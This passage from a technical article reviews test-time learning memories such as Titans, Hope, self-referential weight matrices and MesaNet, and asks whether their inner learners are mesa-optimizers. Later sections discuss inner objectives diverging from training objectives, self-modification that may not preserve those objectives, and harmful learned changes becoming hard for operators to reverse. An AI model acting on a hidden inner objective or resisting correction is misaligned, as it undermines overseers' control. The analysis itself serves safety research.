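Without momentum, no model learned the game in the usual training time. With momentum, all of them learned it when the wait was about 50 steps, and 40 percent did when it was about 100. When Waide and Lieck trained longer without momentum, two models learned the game with the shorter wait. These models could keep the list only by forgetting more slowly, and training had lowered their forgetting rate, α, to about 0.05.

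Learning to remember also depended on luck, because the outer loop in this experiment did not backpropagate from one chunk to the next and so couldn't directly reward writing down an instruction. Some trace of the instruction had to survive by chance before training could build on it. Runs stayed at the level of random guessing and then jumped to perfect scores, and models with more parallel memories got there sooner. The models made no mistakes when each instruction came with a label that reappeared at recall time, a kind of label the rule about emails would not have. When they got only a single signal to start repeating, they lost between 5.6 and 5.8 points on a list of ten, where random guessing loses 9.

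A memory that favors surprising tokens may also lose early instructions. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) retracts an earlier claim that storing surprising tokens in a separate cache improves recall, and investigates why the method failed. The cache stored a token if its reconstruction error was high compared with that of recent tokens. At the start of a text, the memory has not yet adapted to it, so every token has a high error and none stands out. The cache held 0 to 1 percent of items placed a tenth of the way into the text, and 49 to 66 percent of items placed halfway through the longer texts. Swamynathan thinks Titans may share this bias. But Titans has no threshold, so the high error of early tokens would make it write them strongly into memory unless θ is low. The risk would then be that it stores an instruction along with everything around it, and later text overwrites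 it. The experiment used one training run of a 15.8-million-parameter model, which failed to retrieve the items even when Swamynathan forced them into the cache.

Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which combines attention with a gated memory, and a similar model, Falcon-H1. They had each model read a context, deleted what either the attention layers or the gated memory had stored from it, and then asked a question. When the context contained an instruction, such as to answer only in French, the gated memory alone preserved 70 to 80 percent of the model's usual compliance. With only the attention store, compliance fell to about 1 percent. The model could still name French when asked which language it was supposed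 to use, but it answered ordinary questions in English.

So a gated memory can carry an instruction, and in these models most of the instruction's effect came through that memory. But the tasks were small and synthetic, and an instruction about language applies to every word that follows, so keeping it improves prediction immediately. A rule about emails brings no such steady benefit, and is closer to the game that Waide and Lieck's models had difficulty with.

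### What gated memories lose

In the same experiments, Afendulev and colleagues' models scored zero at looking up a value in a small dictionary or an item in a list when they had only the gated memory. They also tended to say that a list had included words it hadn't, such as "sleep" after a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream". The memory had kept the list's theme but not its individual words. It could similarly keep an instruction's general caution about emails but lose the one permitted address.

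Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, measured what Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba 2, forgets when it reads ordinary text. They trained a second network to reconstruct up to 256 tokens of text from Mamba's memory, then checked what was missing. In news text, the smallest Mamba model lost 50.8 percent of numbers and 35.8 percent of organisation names. A model about ten times larger lost 22.7 percent of numbers and 12.3 percent of organisation names. Some of these errors may come from the reconstructing network rather than from Mamba's memory.

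Numbers were also the category whose distinct tokens each appeared least often in the training data. Omissions were more common in text that was harder for the smallest model to predict, the opposite of what a memory that prioritises surprises should produce. Mamba has no surprise term, so Titans may do better, but the comparison shows how easily a learned memory can end up keeping what is common over what a user needs.

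### Preference or filter?

One can argue that a model with such habits has preferences about what it remembers. A fixed-size memory can't keep everything, so keeping one item means losing another. Training shaped the gates according to the results of this trade-off, and they now make it consistently. Economists similarly infer preferences from choices, without examining what happens inside the chooser. On this view, a memory that reliably retained a user's praise and dropped the user's corrections would prefer praise, whatever the mechanism.

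We can also regard a gate as a filter. For each token, α is the output of a fixed function of that token's vector. The function does not compare the outcomes of keeping and losing an item in memory. A spam filter also sorts consistently after training on past results, and few people would say that it has a goal.

The filter reading fits Waide and Lieck's results better. A system that prefers an outcome should look for another route when the usual one is blocked. Their models without momentum seem to have done this, since they kept the instructions by forgetting less, but the outer loop found that solution during training. Nothing in the update rule would lead a finished model to lower its α because someone had switched off its momentum.

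This account may not fit every model, because the layers below a gate compute the vector it takes as input. If those layers determined which memories would serve some aim and encoded the result in the vector, a very simple gate could keep those memories. The preference would then be in the layers, and a record of gate values alone would not reveal it. Waide and Lieck found no sign of this in their gate measurements, but they studied three-layer models playing a memory game.

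## Can a network rewrite its own update rule?

In Titans, the outer loop trains the functions that turn a token into a key, a value and a set of gates. Those functions stay fixed while the model reads a document, and only the contents of the memory change. More ambitious work lets the model change the functions too, so that what it reads can alter how it learns from later text.

In 1992 and 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that could read and change any of their own weights. They did this one weight at a time through special inputs and outputs, giving each weight's index as a binary number. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the idea from newer parts, using a single matrix that changes itself. This avoids a regress, because if a separate network changed the slow weights, its own weights would be fixed,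 and making them changeable would take yet another network.

### A matrix that updates itself

Their self-referential weight matrix, W, does the work of both the slow and the fast weights in one layer. Given an input x, it produces an output, a key k, a query q and a step size θ, and then it changes itself:

output, k, q, θ = Wx

new W = W + θ(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

Wk is what the matrix currently returns for the key, and Wq is the target. The query therefore helps write to the memory, whereas in Titans it is used only for reading. The factor kᵀ, the key written as a row, turns the correction into a matrix of changes that shifts what W returns for this key and similar ones. This is the delta rule, except that the matrix itself supplies the value to store. The full version also squashes θ to between 0 and 1, gives four parts of the matrix separate step sizes, and converts each input, key and query into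 positive numbers that add up to 1.

In the smallest case, the input is the number 1 and W is a column of four numbers. The table leaves out the squashing.

| | Output | Key | Query | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W before | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Returned for the key (W × 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Target (W × 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| W after | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.875 | 0.625 |

Each entry moves halfway to its target, because the step size is 0.5 and the key is 1. The entry that produces the step size also moves, so the matrix will learn faster from the next input. If the same input came again, the output would rise by 1.22 instead of 0.5.

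The outer loop trains only the starting entries of W. These can't all be zero, since a matrix of zeros would return zero for every key and query and so never change. DeltaNet, the delta-rule memory that Irie and colleagues started from, can begin at zero because separate slow weights supply its values.

### What self-modification added

Irie and colleagues first tested the matrix on learning from a few examples. The model read a short sequence of labelled images from five classes, then classified a new image. With one example per class, it was right 97.4 percent of the time on handwritten characters and 47.0 percent on photographs. DeltaNet, whose slow weights stay fixed, scored 97.2 and 47.0 percent. With five photographs per class, DeltaNet was slightly ahead, at 62.7 percent to 61.4. Self-modification therefore made little difference on a single kind of task.

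The ability to rewrite its own update rule should help a network more when the task changes partway through, because a model with fixed slow weights has to adapt to both tasks in the same way. In a second experiment, the self-referential matrix and DeltaNet each classified a stream of characters, receiving each correct label one step late, and the stream then switched to photographs without warning. The two models did equally well on the characters. After the switch, the self-referential matrix averaged 53.3 percent accuracy and DeltaNet 50.4 percent.

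The third experiment trained one agent on six video games at once and tested it on new levels.

| Memory in the agent | Normalised test score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Self-referential matrix with its updates switched off | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| DeltaNet | 18.6 | 1.7 |
| Self-referential matrix | 20.0 | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement came from having fast weights at all. The further gain over DeltaNet was smaller than the variation between runs and test levels. The trained agent could change how fast it learned, but its step sizes only varied between 0.50 and 0.65.

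The matrix's changes to itself had to accumulate to improve the test score. When Irie and colleagues reset the matrix every 50 steps, the score fell to 16.1, about the same as with no self-modification. The outer loop had backpropagated through only 50 steps at a time, so the agent benefited from running its update rule for longer than the meta-gradient covered. Irie and colleagues also warn, citing Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, that nothing guarantees the matrix's changes to itself will preserve its training objective in the long run.

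### Hope's self-generated targets

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al.) applies the same idea to Titans. Self-modifying Titans, the first half of the paper's Hope model, replaces the fixed matrices that produce keys, values and gates with small memories that keep learning. One of its five memories stores content, as in Titans, and the other four produce the key k, the value v, the step size θ and the retention r, the share of its old contents that a memory keeps (1 − α in Titans' notation).

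Each memory also generates its own target, by taking v as an input. For a memory M, the target is M(v), and the inner loss is

‖M(k) − M(v)‖²

The model treats the target as a constant when it takes the gradient. It then updates all five memories with the same formula:

new M = M(rI − θkkᵀ) − θ × (gradient of the loss at M)

I is the identity matrix, so rI multiplies everything in the memory by r. θkkᵀ removes part of what the memory already returns for the current key. Behrouz and colleagues added it because neighbouring tokens are closely related, and they wanted each update to depend on what the memory already holds. The formula is exact when M is a single matrix, but Hope's memories are two-layer networks.

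A self-generated target changes whenever the memory changes. Suppose the content memory M is a single number that starts at 1, and the other memories keep producing k = 1, v = 4, θ = 0.25 and r = 0.9. The target would stay at 4 in Titans, but in Hope it is 4 times the current value of M. The table uses the loss with a factor of ½.

| Token | M before | Target | M after | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
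| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.96 | 7.84 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 7.84 | 2.74 | 10.98 |

Every update brings M closer to the old target, but the new target is further away than the old one was. After ten tokens, M is about 29 and its target is about 116. If v equaled k, the target would match the memory's output and the loss would be zero, no matter how little useful information the memory contained. So the inner loss is an even worse guide to what the model is accomplishing in Hope than in Titans.

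### Is it really learning its own update algorithm?

Behrouz and colleagues describe Hope as "learning its own update algorithm". The table shows which parts of each model's update algorithm can change while the model runs.

| Part of the update | Titans | Self-referential matrix | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a token becomes a key | Fixed | Changes | Changes |
| How the model produces the target | Fixed | Changes | Changes |
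| How a token sets the step size | Fixed | Changes | Changes |
| How a token sets forgetting | Fixed | No forgetting | Changes |
| Query for reading the memory | Fixed | No separate query | Fixed |
| Inner loss | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: squared error, implied by the delta rule | Fixed: squared error |
| Form of the update | Fixed: gradient descent with momentum | Fixed: delta rule | Fixed: gradient descent with a delta-rule correction |

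Hope cannot replace squared error with another loss, or gradient descent with another procedure. Like Titans, it processes its input in chunks, so its update rule changes between chunks but not within them. *Nested Learning* describes the query as the only projection that doesn't adapt, but the paper's update equation and one of its experiments include an adaptive query.

That experiment measured how much each adaptive part contributes. The complete model had a perplexity of 12.24 and a reasoning accuracy of 58.1 percent. Fixing the value projection raised perplexity to 13.90 and lowered accuracy to 55.1 percent. Fixing the key projection resulted in 13.77 and 56.9 percent, and fixing the query projection in 12.19 and 57.4 percent. Adapting keys and values clearly helped, while adapting queries made little difference.

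Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, show that a large enough network with fixed weights and a changing memory can compute anything that a network that rewrites all its weights can. The fixed network can store the other network's weights in its memory, compute each change to them, and store the result. So when an outer loop trains the starting values, self-reference doesn't let the network compute any new functions, although it may make some functions easier to find.

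Behrouz and colleagues' tests fit this argument. Hope and the self-referential matrix both scored 100 percent on a set of state-tracking tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A transformer got less than half right on that task, and DeltaNet scored 98.2 percent on one set of strings and 10.1 percent on another. But an LSTM, which has fixed weights and a changing memory, also scored 100 percent on every task. Hope's practical advantage over the LSTM is that it can process many tokens in parallel during training.

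One can correctly describe Hope either as rewriting its update rule or as applying one fixed rule to a larger memory that includes its own settings. The rewriting is real in a narrower sense that matters to someone inspecting the model, because they can tell from the trained weights only how Hope will learn from the first chunk. To find out how it will learn after 50,000 tokens, they have to run it on those tokens.

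### Learning without an explicit outer loop

In all of these designs, an outer loop trains the starting weights by gradient descent. Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without this loop. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts with a randomly initialised self-referential network and lets it change its own weights while it attempts a task. The method stores each resulting version and chooses which to run next, strongly favouring those that earned more reward. It uses no gradients and no hand-designed rule for changing the weights.

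Kirsch and Schmidhuber's first task was a choice between two slot machines, one that always pays and one that never does. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the network always chose the paying one. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. On Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and learned to keep the pole up for about 100 steps. They infer that selection favoured versions good at improving themselves, as well as versions good at balancing. When the two slot machines swapped roles at random, the network learned to switch between them, but only if it received the reward as an input.

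These problems are very small, and the outer loop is probably still there. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their selection step is itself a minimal optimizer. In mesa-optimization terms, it is plausibly a base optimizer, because it still favours networks according to their reward, although it no longer determines how they change.

### Keeping self-modification stable

Something similar to the runaway memory in the Hope example has happened in practice. In *VisionHOPE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an image-recognition model from the same five memories, using single matrices in place of Hope's two-layer networks. The model scans each image in four directions and updates its memories row by row or column by column. Training became unstable when they used the update without restrictions. The memories produce the quantities that control their own next update, so anything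 that enlarges them can compound.

Their solution limits the step size. The main limit depends on how far the key and value are apart, and on how much room forgetting has left for new material:

limit = (1 − r) / ‖k − v‖

In the one-number example, k and v differ by 3 and r is 0.9, so the limit is 0.1/3, or about 0.033. A smooth cap reduces the step size from 0.25 to roughly that limit. M then shrinks by 3 percent per token instead of growing by 40 percent. A second limit applies to the part of the update that retains old contents. Peng and colleagues prove that with both limits, the overall size of each memory can never increase during a scan.

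Without the first limit, the model's numbers overflowed early in training. Removing the second made no difference to accuracy, probably because it rarely came into effect. The result shows that a model that can rewrite its update rule may need a hand-written limit to be usable at all, although Peng and colleagues worked with images and simpler memories, so it doesn't show that Hope is unstable. With the limit, the memory still produces a step size, but a formula that the model cannot change sets how much of it is applied.

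The benefit of self-modification was again modest. The small version of VisionHOPE classified 82.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.7 percent when only the content memory could change and the other four stayed at their trained values. All five memories return to their trained starting values for each new image, so nothing the model learns about how to learn while processing one image carries over to the next.

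### Which changes last?

Self-modifying Titans likewise loses what it has learned once the context is gone. Hope's second half, the continuum memory system, is designed to keep information longer.

A transformer's attention takes in every new token but loses everything when the context ends, while its feed-forward blocks stay fixed after training. The continuum memory system provides memory between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. For example, three blocks might update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. Each block adds up its gradients over its interval and applies them in a single step. After 50,000 tokens, the fastest block would have changed 50 times and the slowest 5 times. In a language model, the inner loss for these blocks is next-token prediction error, as in end-to-end test-time training.

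When the fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it. How long a change lasts depends on how the designers connect the blocks. In a nested version, each block keeps its changes only until the next slower block is due to update, then resets to a starting state learned at the slower level. With the rates above, the fastest block would reset after every five updates. In a sequential version, the blocks follow one another and the outer loop trains all their starting states together. A change then survives from one session to the next only if the operator saves the updated blocks instead of restoring the originals.

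Behrouz and colleagues tested this part by converting existing Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave the feed-forward blocks different update rates and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models kept their ordinary attention layers and did not include self-modifying Titans, so the experiment did not test whether a self-rewritten update rule helps.

In one test, models sorted texts into categories introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of customer request to a bank. The converted models were more accurate than the originals given the same extra training, and also beat two methods designed to prevent forgetting. In another test, a model learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages it had not encountered in pretraining, using only material in its context. The ordinary model translated well after learning one language alone, but after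 learning both in turn it did little better than it could from pretraining alone. The converted model with three added levels of memory came close to the ordinary model's single-language scores, while versions with fewer added levels improved less.

The complete Hope model, which includes self-modifying Titans, was trained from scratch. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 58.0 percent on reasoning and language tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a transformer. Its recall of details over long texts was less impressive. The table shows percent accuracy at 16,000 tokens.

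| Item to retrieve | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| A long random identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| The entry for one key among many | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope improves on Titans in each case but remains well behind the transformer, which can look back at the text itself. Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting is not "solved" in general, since a network with limited capacity must forget some things to store others.

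### Moving memories into lasting weights

*Language Models Need Sleep* tries to ease that limit by adding capacity. It starts from the premise that Hope's blocks only postpone forgetting, because new knowledge has to fit into the same weights as the old. It therefore gives the model periods without new text, during which the model reorganises what it has learned.

A sleep period starts when one of the faster blocks is due for an update. The model computes the update but doesn't apply it yet. It adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, to the next slower block. The model without the update then acts as a teacher and generates text. A copy with the update and the new expert learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions. Only the expert's weights change during this step, which protects what the slower block had already learned. Reinforcement learning then rewards the copy for continuing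 the teacher's passages with the same meaning or similar wording. Finally, the model applies the postponed update, activates the new expert and clears any experts that earlier sleep periods had added to the faster block.

The second stage, dreaming, resembles ordinary self-training. The model writes synthetic examples about recent material, sometimes bringing in a random unrelated expert to encourage new combinations. It keeps the examples likely to change it most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. An example earns a reward of 1 if the copy then does better on a task and 0 otherwise, and the model learns to write more examples like those that earned a reward. Dreaming thus adds another objective alongside the inner loss and the meta-training target, and someone has to choose the task that defines it.

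In the main test of lasting knowledge, models absorbed Wikipedia passages and then answered questions without seeing the passages. In SEAL, an earlier method, a model writes its own training data.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure to the passage | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
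| Complete sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming, which builds on SEAL. Moving memories between blocks contributes much less, though it seems to help more when there are many passages to absorb. On eight abstract puzzles with five attempts at each, the method succeeded 80 percent of the time and SEAL 72.5 percent, a difference of three attempts.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) also uses the term "sleep", but for something less permanent. Its model makes several extra passes over a text before the text leaves its attention store. More passes made the model better at reasoning about material it could no longer look up, but they refine only the fast weights.

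In the version that writes to lasting weights, a harmful change can become hard to reverse. Each new expert is stored separately at first, so an operator who noticed a harmful change could switch that expert off. But when the block containing that expert is next due for an update, the model distils the block's contents into a new expert one level down and clears the old one. The harmful change would then be mixed with everything else the model had moved with it.

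## Is the inner learner a mesa-optimizer?

Whether these designs contain mesa-optimizers depends partly on how they work and partly on how one interprets the definition. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that was itself produced by a search in the outer loop.

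The first two conditions are easy to meet. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights, so the options an optimizer searches don't have to be actions. They also count gradient descent, although it doesn't compare a list of candidates. They concede that nobody has a general, precise definition of "optimizer".

The fourth condition is harder to apply. Hubinger and colleagues exclude what they call meta-optimization, where the outer system's task is to produce a good optimizer, for example by tuning gradient descent. In mesa-optimization, the outer system trains a model for a different task, such as predicting text, and the model comes to contain an optimizer because that helps with the task. Titans has features of both. Its outer loop minimizes next-token error, partly by tuning an optimizer that the designers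 built in.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when training will favor an optimizer. Suppose the environment has N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training has a total budget of P, measured in how many times it can halve the set of candidate policies. The trained model can do an amount x of this work itself in each situation, and it costs training f(x) to find a model that can do so. In the toy model, training picks the x that maximizes

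(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to spread its tuning over all N kinds of situation, while the model can apply all of its work to the one it is in. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best x is N/2, so the model should do 1 unit of work itself with 2 kinds of situation and 10 units with 20. The one-number memory showed the same effect, since a learner was worth having only when the sequences varied enough.

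### An optimizer that training found

An ordinary transformer has no built-in inner gradient step, but it can improve at a task when its input includes a few examples. This ability is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the transformer's attention layers have learned to perform gradient descent on those examples.

Suppose the input is 1, 2, 4 and the model has to predict the next number. The sequence contains two training pairs, 1 followed by 2 and 2 followed by 4. A learner could use gradient descent to fit a multiplier Φ that turns each number into the next, starting from Φ = 0 and minimizing half the squared error summed over the pairs. The gradient at 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, one step changes Φ to 2, and the prediction is 2 × 4 = 8.

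An attention layer without softmax can produce the same 8 without computing Φ. It uses 4 as the query, the earlier numbers 1 and 2 as keys, and the numbers that followed them, 2 and 4, as values. Multiplying the query by each key gives 4 and 8. Weighting the values by these products and adding the results gives 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40. If the slow weights scale this by 0.2, the output is 8.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* showed this equivalence for regression, the task of fitting a function to examples. When the researchers trained small attention-only transformers on regression problems, the learned weights sometimes matched the construction, and otherwise the models behaved much like gradient descent. But training a model only on regression problems effectively trains it to become a learner. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel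 and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same behavior appears when a model is trained only to predict the next element of a sequence.

The researchers generated their sequences from simulated systems. In the simplest kind, each state was the previous state multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise. They drew a new random matrix for every sequence, so a model could not do well by memorizing one and had to estimate each matrix from the sequence itself.

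The clearest result came from the smallest model, a single attention layer without softmax. Its error converged to that of one gradient step with the best possible step size and starting weights, and the layer's weights almost exactly matched the predicted pattern. Ordinary training had thus found a starting point and a step size for an inner learner. The outer loop plays a similar role in designs with a built-in inner loop. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), for example, the outer loop learns the initial fast weights and the functions that set the step size.

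Deeper models were harder to interpret. In a six-layer version, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) with 16 with almost no loss in performance, but they found the resulting formula difficult to interpret. They therefore used linear probes, simple decoders trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes read the next element more accurately from later layers, as expected if the layers improve a prediction step by step.

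The researchers then studied standard seven-layer transformers with softmax attention. The first layer combined each element with the one before it, which creates the pairs an inner learner would train on. Replacing a later attention layer with a version without softmax made little difference, provided the elements had enough dimensions. As the context grew, the models' errors fell almost exactly as the theoretical procedure's did, even though the researchers had tuned that procedure for accuracy rather than to imitate the models.

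These results vary in strength. A probe shows that information is present in a layer but not that the model uses it, and two different algorithms can have the same error curve. A mistake that the models shared with a least-squares learner is more persuasive. When von Oswald and colleagues gave the models a list of inputs and labels, the models also paired each label with the unrelated input that came next, and their error rose briefly before it fell. A least-squares learner trained on every neighboring pair did the same. Still, all of this evidence comes from synthetic data, and von Oswald and colleagues say more work is needed to find out what happens outside such controlled settings.

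### Building the discovery into a layer

A step size of 0.2 happened to be right for the sequence 1, 2, 4. For 1, 3, 9, the same step size would set Φ to 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 3 × 9) = 6, but the right multiplier is 3. Least squares avoids this error by dividing the sum of the products by the sum of the squared inputs, which gives 10/5 = 2 for the first sequence and 30/10 = 3 for the second.

A transformer needs many layers to approximate this division, so von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer, which computes the least-squares answer directly, with a small penalty on large weights. A two-layer model with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed every other model they tried, including the seven-layer transformers.

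The first mesa-layer had to process its input one token at a time, which made training slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a parallel version with a learned forgetting gate, which can make older key-value pairs count less. The mesa-layer finds the matrix with the lowest loss on all the pairs so far, whereas DeltaNet takes one gradient step on the latest pair. The mesa-layer doesn't have to store the pairs, because two running sums, matrix versions of the 10 and the 5 above, contain everything it needs. An iterative solver uses these sums to compute the answer for each query.

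A MesaNet with a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of text, had an average perplexity of 13.79 over six text collections, about the same as a transformer's and slightly lower than Gated DeltaNet's 13.87. On tests of recall from context, MesaNet scored 41.8 percent, compared with 39.5 for Gated DeltaNet and 52.3 for the transformer. MesaNet's solver always took 30 steps during training. When it was allowed to stop once its answer was accurate enough, it took about 9 steps on average, and MesaNet performed just as well.

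MesaNet's solver keeps improving its answer until it is accurate enough, which makes it more fully a search than a single gradient step. But the designers wrote the solver. In the MesaNet paper, von Oswald and colleagues relate their work to mesa-optimization because training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". They chose the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2023 to stress that a model had acquired its optimizer through training. In that sense, neither MesaNet nor Titans is a mesa-optimizer.

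### Do trained language models do the same?

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made a stronger claim about real language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, arguing that a model given examples in its prompt implicitly fine-tunes itself. As evidence, they found that such examples change a model's internal activity in a similar way to actual fine-tuning on the same examples.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which could not learn in context. One measure compares the directions in which in-context learning and gradient descent change the output of the attention layers, with 1 meaning identical directions. On one set of film reviews, the trained model scored 0.05 and the untrained one 0.09. On a second measure, which compares changes in where the model attends, the trained model scored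 higher on three of five datasets. Deutch and colleagues also found that the original scoring method can give two random changes a similarity of 0.25.

Besides these measurement problems, fine-tuning and in-context learning use different information. In fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on gradients from all the later layers, but when the model reads a prompt, an early layer receives nothing from later ones. Deutch and colleagues stress that this counts against the idea that the model fine-tunes itself. The experiments on synthetic data concern a different claim, that the model fits a much smaller model represented in its activity.

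Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the synthetic results carry over either. Two of the weight matrices in the proposed construction would have to be more than 99.99 percent zeros in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. They also gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, and its answers changed with the order. Gradient descent on the whole set would give the same result in any order, because it adds up the examples' gradients. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

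The question remains open. *Learning without training* (2025) still calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) show that when a prompt contains a model's earlier attempts and their scores, attention can weight those attempts much as a standard reinforcement learning method would, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* raises the more basic problem of how a language model would work out from an ordinary prompt what loss to minimize. A list of number pairs suggests squared error, but a request for a poem doesn't suggest any loss that definite.

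### Five designs and four conditions

Titans and its relatives don't raise the same doubt about whether an inner learner exists, because it is written into their code. The table compares three of these designs with the transformer from the synthetic experiments and with an agent that an outer loop has trained to learn new tasks by trial and error.

| Design | Search | Options | Objective | Source of the optimizer |
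|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on synthetic sequences | Roughly one gradient step per layer | Coefficients of a small linear model | Squared error, implied by the weights | Outer loop |
| Titans | Gradient steps with momentum | Contents of the memory | Squared error, with learned targets | Designers |
| End-to-end test-time training | One gradient step per thousand or so tokens | Weights of some feed-forward layers | Next-token prediction error | Designers |
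| Hope | Gradient steps with a delta-rule correction | Contents of memories, including those that set keys, values and gates | Squared error, with self-generated targets | Designers |
| Meta-trained reinforcement learning agent | Unknown | Perhaps policies | Unknown | Outer loop, if there is one |

In all three built-in designs, gradient descent searches over fast weights, not over actions or possible next tokens. Titans, for example, does not try out several words and pick the one that lowers its memory's error. The memory's contents affect the output, but the slow weights determine how. This matters because Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-objective as the criterion a model uses to choose between possible outputs. But they also say that a mesa-optimizer is a network that implements some optimization process, which describes Titans well.

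The third condition, an explicitly represented objective, has caused the most argument. The layer in the attention example contained a scaling factor of 0.2 and some multiplications, but no loss. A forum post about the regression results, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes the commenter nostalgebraist's objection that calling a program an optimizer is "vacuous" if it can't adapt to a change of objective, because one can always find some function that the program's behavior maximizes. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that their bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

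Titans passes nostalgebraist's test, at least from the designers' side, because they can replace squared error with another loss and leave the rest of the program alone. This is roughly how they made Yaad, whose learned threshold also gives the running model a little control over the loss.

The delta-rule layers in models like K3 are a less clear case. Engineers derived the gradient by hand, and the program contains only the resulting correction. A version that stored the loss and differentiated it for every token would make exactly the same updates. If only the second version has an explicit objective, then whether a layer has one depends on how someone wrote the code, not on what the memory does. In these designs, "explicitly represented" describes how easily a person could find the objective and change it.

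The agent in the last row is the least understood. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered work of this kind the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers, and they cited two projects, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* and *RL²*. In the first, the network coped with very different environments without retraining, and its developers inferred that it must be running its own learning procedure. But they inferred this from behavior, which can't settle whether a system is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. For example, an agent facing two slot machines could do quite well by staying with a machine that has just paid and switching after a loss. It would adapt to its experience without searching for anything or representing an objective.

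### Does it matter who wrote the optimizer?

In the broadest sense, a mesa-optimizer is any optimizer inside a trained network, however simple. The same forum post quotes another commenter, davidad, who took the regression results as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". A narrower definition includes only optimizers that training found without anyone asking for them. Under that definition, the transformer in the synthetic experiments would still qualify, but Titans, Hope and end-to-end test-time training would not.

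The narrow use fits the first of the two dangers in the 2019 paper, that a system might contain a powerful optimizer its programmers never intended. It fits the second, a mismatch between inner and outer objectives, less well. Hubinger and colleagues still call models with hard-coded optimization mesa-optimizers, and ask whether their objectives will match the outer loop's. It seems best to ask separately where the optimizer and its objective came from. In Titans, the designers supplied the optimizer, but training supplied most of the objective's content.

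Who wrote the optimizer also matters in practice, because a hand-written one is easier to inspect and control. An engineer can record the inner loss in Titans at every token, freeze the memory, or cap the step size, as VisionHOPE's designers did. In a recurrent network that has learned to learn, nobody knows which weights represent the objective, if any do. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest that hard-coding the optimizer might let people specify or train its objective directly. Titans has only part of this advantage, because its memory's targets are learned.

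Training could still produce a second optimizer in the rest of a network that has a built-in one. Hubinger and colleagues expect strong built-in optimization to reduce the benefit of finding another. But they also expect memory to make complex searches easier, because a network can save intermediate results and return to them. Titans and Hope have both built-in optimization and memory, and no experiment has measured which effect is stronger. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues called a network that keeps its state from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical". Hope would be such a network if its operator saved the updated blocks between sessions.

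### Steered optimizers

Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, describes another way for a system to have inner and outer layers with different objectives. People write the inner layer, an algorithm that learns about the world, makes plans and acts. It runs continuously without being reset, perhaps for its whole existence. The outer layer monitors it and sends rewards or other signals to steer it toward the right goals.

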